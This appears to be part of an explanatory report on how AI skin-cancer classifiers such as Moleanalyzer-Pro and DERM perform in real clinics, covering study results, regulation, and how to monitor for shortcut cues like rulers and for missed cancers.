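Restrictions on input images can prevent some errors, but they limit where a study's results apply. According to HealthDay's *AAD*, researchers tested a product called DERM+ on images taken with one phone model, the iPhone 11, and one type of lens. The software's suitability checks rejected 82 of 1,074 images. A clinic with a different phone would need new evidence, and any clinic needs a plan for patients whose images the software rejects.

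### An approved classifier in two Australian clinics

Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested Moleanalyzer-Pro in two skin-cancer clinics run by general practitioners in Queensland. Between September 2021 and August 2024, they recruited 325 adults with 373 lesions that the doctors suspected of being melanoma. The doctors photographed each lesion with a digital dermatoscope, then removed it for biopsy. They requested the classifier's score only after the consultation, so it could not influence their decisions.

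Pathologists found 114 melanomas, of which 85 were confined to the top layer of the skin. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, the results were:

| | Classified as suspicious | Classified as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 72 | 42 | 114 |
| Not melanoma | 120 | 139 | 259 |

The classifier's sensitivity was 63.2% and its specificity was 53.7% (the abstract gives 53.9%). The AUC was 0.615 in one clinic and 0.602 in the other. Before the test, a lesion in this group had a 31% chance of being a melanoma. That chance rose to about 38% after a "suspicious" result and fell to about 23% after a "benign" one, so the classifier added little to the doctors' own suspicion.

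The study excluded patients under 18 and lesions larger than 40 millimetres, which did not fit under the camera. It also left out every lesion that the doctors considered harmless. Only one patient had skin type IV and none had darker skin, so the study contains practically no evidence about dark skin.

Miller and colleagues note that American and European studies of the same device found sensitivities of 81.6% to 97.1% and specificities of 78.8% to 88.9%. Lesions that already look suspicious are harder to classify, which probably explains part of the gap, but not all. In one study reviewed by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, doctors had also removed every lesion, and the device still reached a sensitivity of 88.1% and a specificity of 78.8%. Miller and colleagues suggest that the training images may not suit Australian patients. Very early melanomas may also have contributed, since none of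 the invasive ones was more than a millimetre deep.

Shortcuts are another possible explanation, because a ruler or other sign of a doctor's suspicion is less useful for telling cancers from benign lesions when every lesion looked suspicious. But Miller and colleagues did not report how many images contained scale bars, ink or other artefacts, or compare results with and without them. Their study shows that the product performed poorly in these clinics but does not establish why. Researchers could investigate by counting the artefacts in images of the 120 false alarms and the 139 correctly classified benign lesions, then running a paired test on any that were more common among the false alarms.

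### DERM in a hospital in north-west England

Hospital doctors in Salford, near Manchester, ran the most informative recent prospective study, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026). It followed all 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed in its first three months there, starting in November 2024. Patients were not eligible for DERM if they were under 18 or had four or more lesions. DERM also could not be used for lesions that were ulcerated, wider than 2.3 centimetres, previously biopsied, or obscured by hair, tattoos or scars.

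When DERM proposed to discharge a patient, a dermatologist reviewed the images remotely. Dermatologists also reviewed 208 images that DERM could not analyse, about one in six. The other 711 lesions went straight to an in-person appointment.

The researchers calculated accuracy from 353 lesions with a biopsy result. DERM's sensitivity was 95.3% and its specificity 21%, compared with 88.5% and 61% for the first diagnosis that the dermatologists wrote on the biopsy request. Neither comparison is entirely fair. The dermatologists had been worried enough to biopsy all of these cancers, even when they listed a harmless condition first. DERM's specificity is low partly because most of the lesions it classified as benign were never biopsied and so were not counted.

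In 311 cases, DERM proposed a discharge and a dermatologist checked the images. The dermatologists referred 80 of these lesions for an appointment, and four proved to be cancers, none of them melanomas. DERM had labelled three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratoses, which are precancerous patches. Those patients had appointments anyway, but a hospital that gave such patches low priority might have found the cancers late. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the human check may be premature.

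The study explains who was excluded much more clearly than most studies do, but it covers only one hospital and gives a buyer little evidence about shortcuts. The researchers did not publish separate results for images with rulers or ink. Excluding lesions obscured by hair or tattoos removes some possible cues, but only if staff follow the rule.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether patients benefit. In the Dutch trial, researchers randomly gave some participants free access to SkinVision, a phone app. After a year, 2.66% of those with access and 2.27% of the others had been diagnosed with skin cancer, a difference that could be due to chance. But 3.9% of the app group had sought care for benign lesions, compared with 2.6% of the control group. A shortcut that raised scores for harmless moles could contribute to such a difference, as could ordinary errors or anxiety about using the app.

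### Legal duties and recommendations

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to support their claims with clinical evidence, reduce foreseeable risks and monitor their products after sale. Some products certified under the older rules may stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, so a buyer should ask which rules a product was certified under.

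The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need certification by an outside body. Among other new duties, their developers will have to examine training and test data for biases that could affect health and safety. An association between rulers and cancer could well be such a bias. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in October 2026.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise most diagnostic devices of this kind before they go on sale, and manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The authorisation covers a stated use. For example, The Hospitalist reports that the FDA cleared DermaSensor in 2024 to help doctors decide whether to refer patients aged 40 or older whose lesions already look suspicious. DermaSensor measures scattered light instead of analysing photographs,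 so its results don't show how a photograph classifier responds to rulers.

A product accepted in one country may still have to meet different requirements in another. Dutch insurers have paid for SkinVision since 2019, but SkinVision (2026) announced a trial with the Mayo Clinic that the FDA requires for the American market. Digital Health's *AI could speed skin cancer diagnosis, finds NHSE report* explains that Britain's health service may use a product without human supervision only if the product has certificates in particular risk classes.

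The FDA's guidance documents are recommendations, not law. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers describe their data sources, report results for subgroups and plan how to monitor performance. Reporting standards are also voluntary unless a journal or funder requires them. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, and DECIDE-AI covers early use in clinics. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, recommends that studies also report how often a test fails to give a result. A study can follow all these standards even if its model relies on a shortcut, because they govern only what researchers disclose.

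None of these general rules or standards specifies a test for rulers, ink or other artefacts. A manufacturer that knows about such a problem must deal with it as a risk, but a buyer who wants to see a paired test will usually have to ask for one in the contract.

### Changes after the product is in use

A cue's link to cancer can change while the model stays the same, for example when a clinic starts measuring every mole instead of only the worrying ones. A new camera may give skin a pinker tint, which alone lowered the scores of the reproduced Stanford classifier. If family doctors begin to refer patients with less suspicious lesions, a model may give too much weight to cues that came with the earlier referrals.

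To detect such changes, the clinic should record each image's date, camera, lens, software version, referral source, score and decision, and later add the final diagnosis. Staff can also check a random sample of images each month for rulers, ink and other artefacts. The clinic needs to record the software version because manufacturers update their products. One DERM study in the review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues covered two versions because of an update partway through.

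Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a month and the model flags 300, of whom 60 have cancer. After nurses start putting a ruler in every photograph, the model flags 450, of whom 60 still have cancer. The share of flagged patients who have cancer has fallen from 20% to 13%. A change in referrals could produce similar numbers, so the clinic should compare patients from the same referral source before and after the change, then test the model on the same lesions photographed with and without a ruler.

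When a clinic buys a new camera, staff can photograph the same lesions with the old and new cameras and compare the classifier's decisions. Some decisions will change even without a new camera, as they did between repeated shots in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, so the clinic should also repeat some photographs with the old camera to measure this normal variation.

### Why missed cancers are hard to count

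False alarms are usually discovered within weeks, when a dermatologist examines the patient or a biopsy comes back benign. A patient whom the model wrongly discharges has no biopsy, and the cancer may appear months or years later at another hospital. Monitoring will therefore detect false alarms caused by rulers much sooner than missed cancers caused by coloured patches.

The Salford figures show how much a sensitivity estimate can depend on patients who had no biopsy. The published percentages are consistent with DERM detecting 141 of 148 cancers, a sensitivity of 95%. Dermatologists discharged 231 lesions without a biopsy that DERM had also classified as benign. If ten of these were cancers, DERM's true sensitivity would be 141 out of 158, or 89%. There is no evidence that DERM missed that many, but the study could not have counted cancers among these lesions.

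The same problem affects much larger collections of data. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes 8,391 patients whom two hospitals managed with an autonomous classifier. Missed cancers were rare and the researchers identified no harm, but only "within available follow-up". Skin Analytics reports that its product DERM detected 97% of 1,889 melanomas between December 2023 and November 2025, and that 99.9% of negative results for melanoma were correct. The second figure is high partly because few of the lesions were melanomas. Both figures also depend on how the company found out what happened to discharged patients.

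Clinics can reduce the uncertainty by searching pathology and cancer records for discharged patients after a fixed period, such as one or two years. They can also ask a random sample of these patients to see a dermatologist soon after discharge. The sample has to be large. If one in 200 discharged lesions is a cancer, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none, and the clinic would need to examine about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. To learn whether an artefact contributed to the missed cancers, the clinic would need enough of them to compare images with and without the artefact, which may require pooling records from many hospitals.
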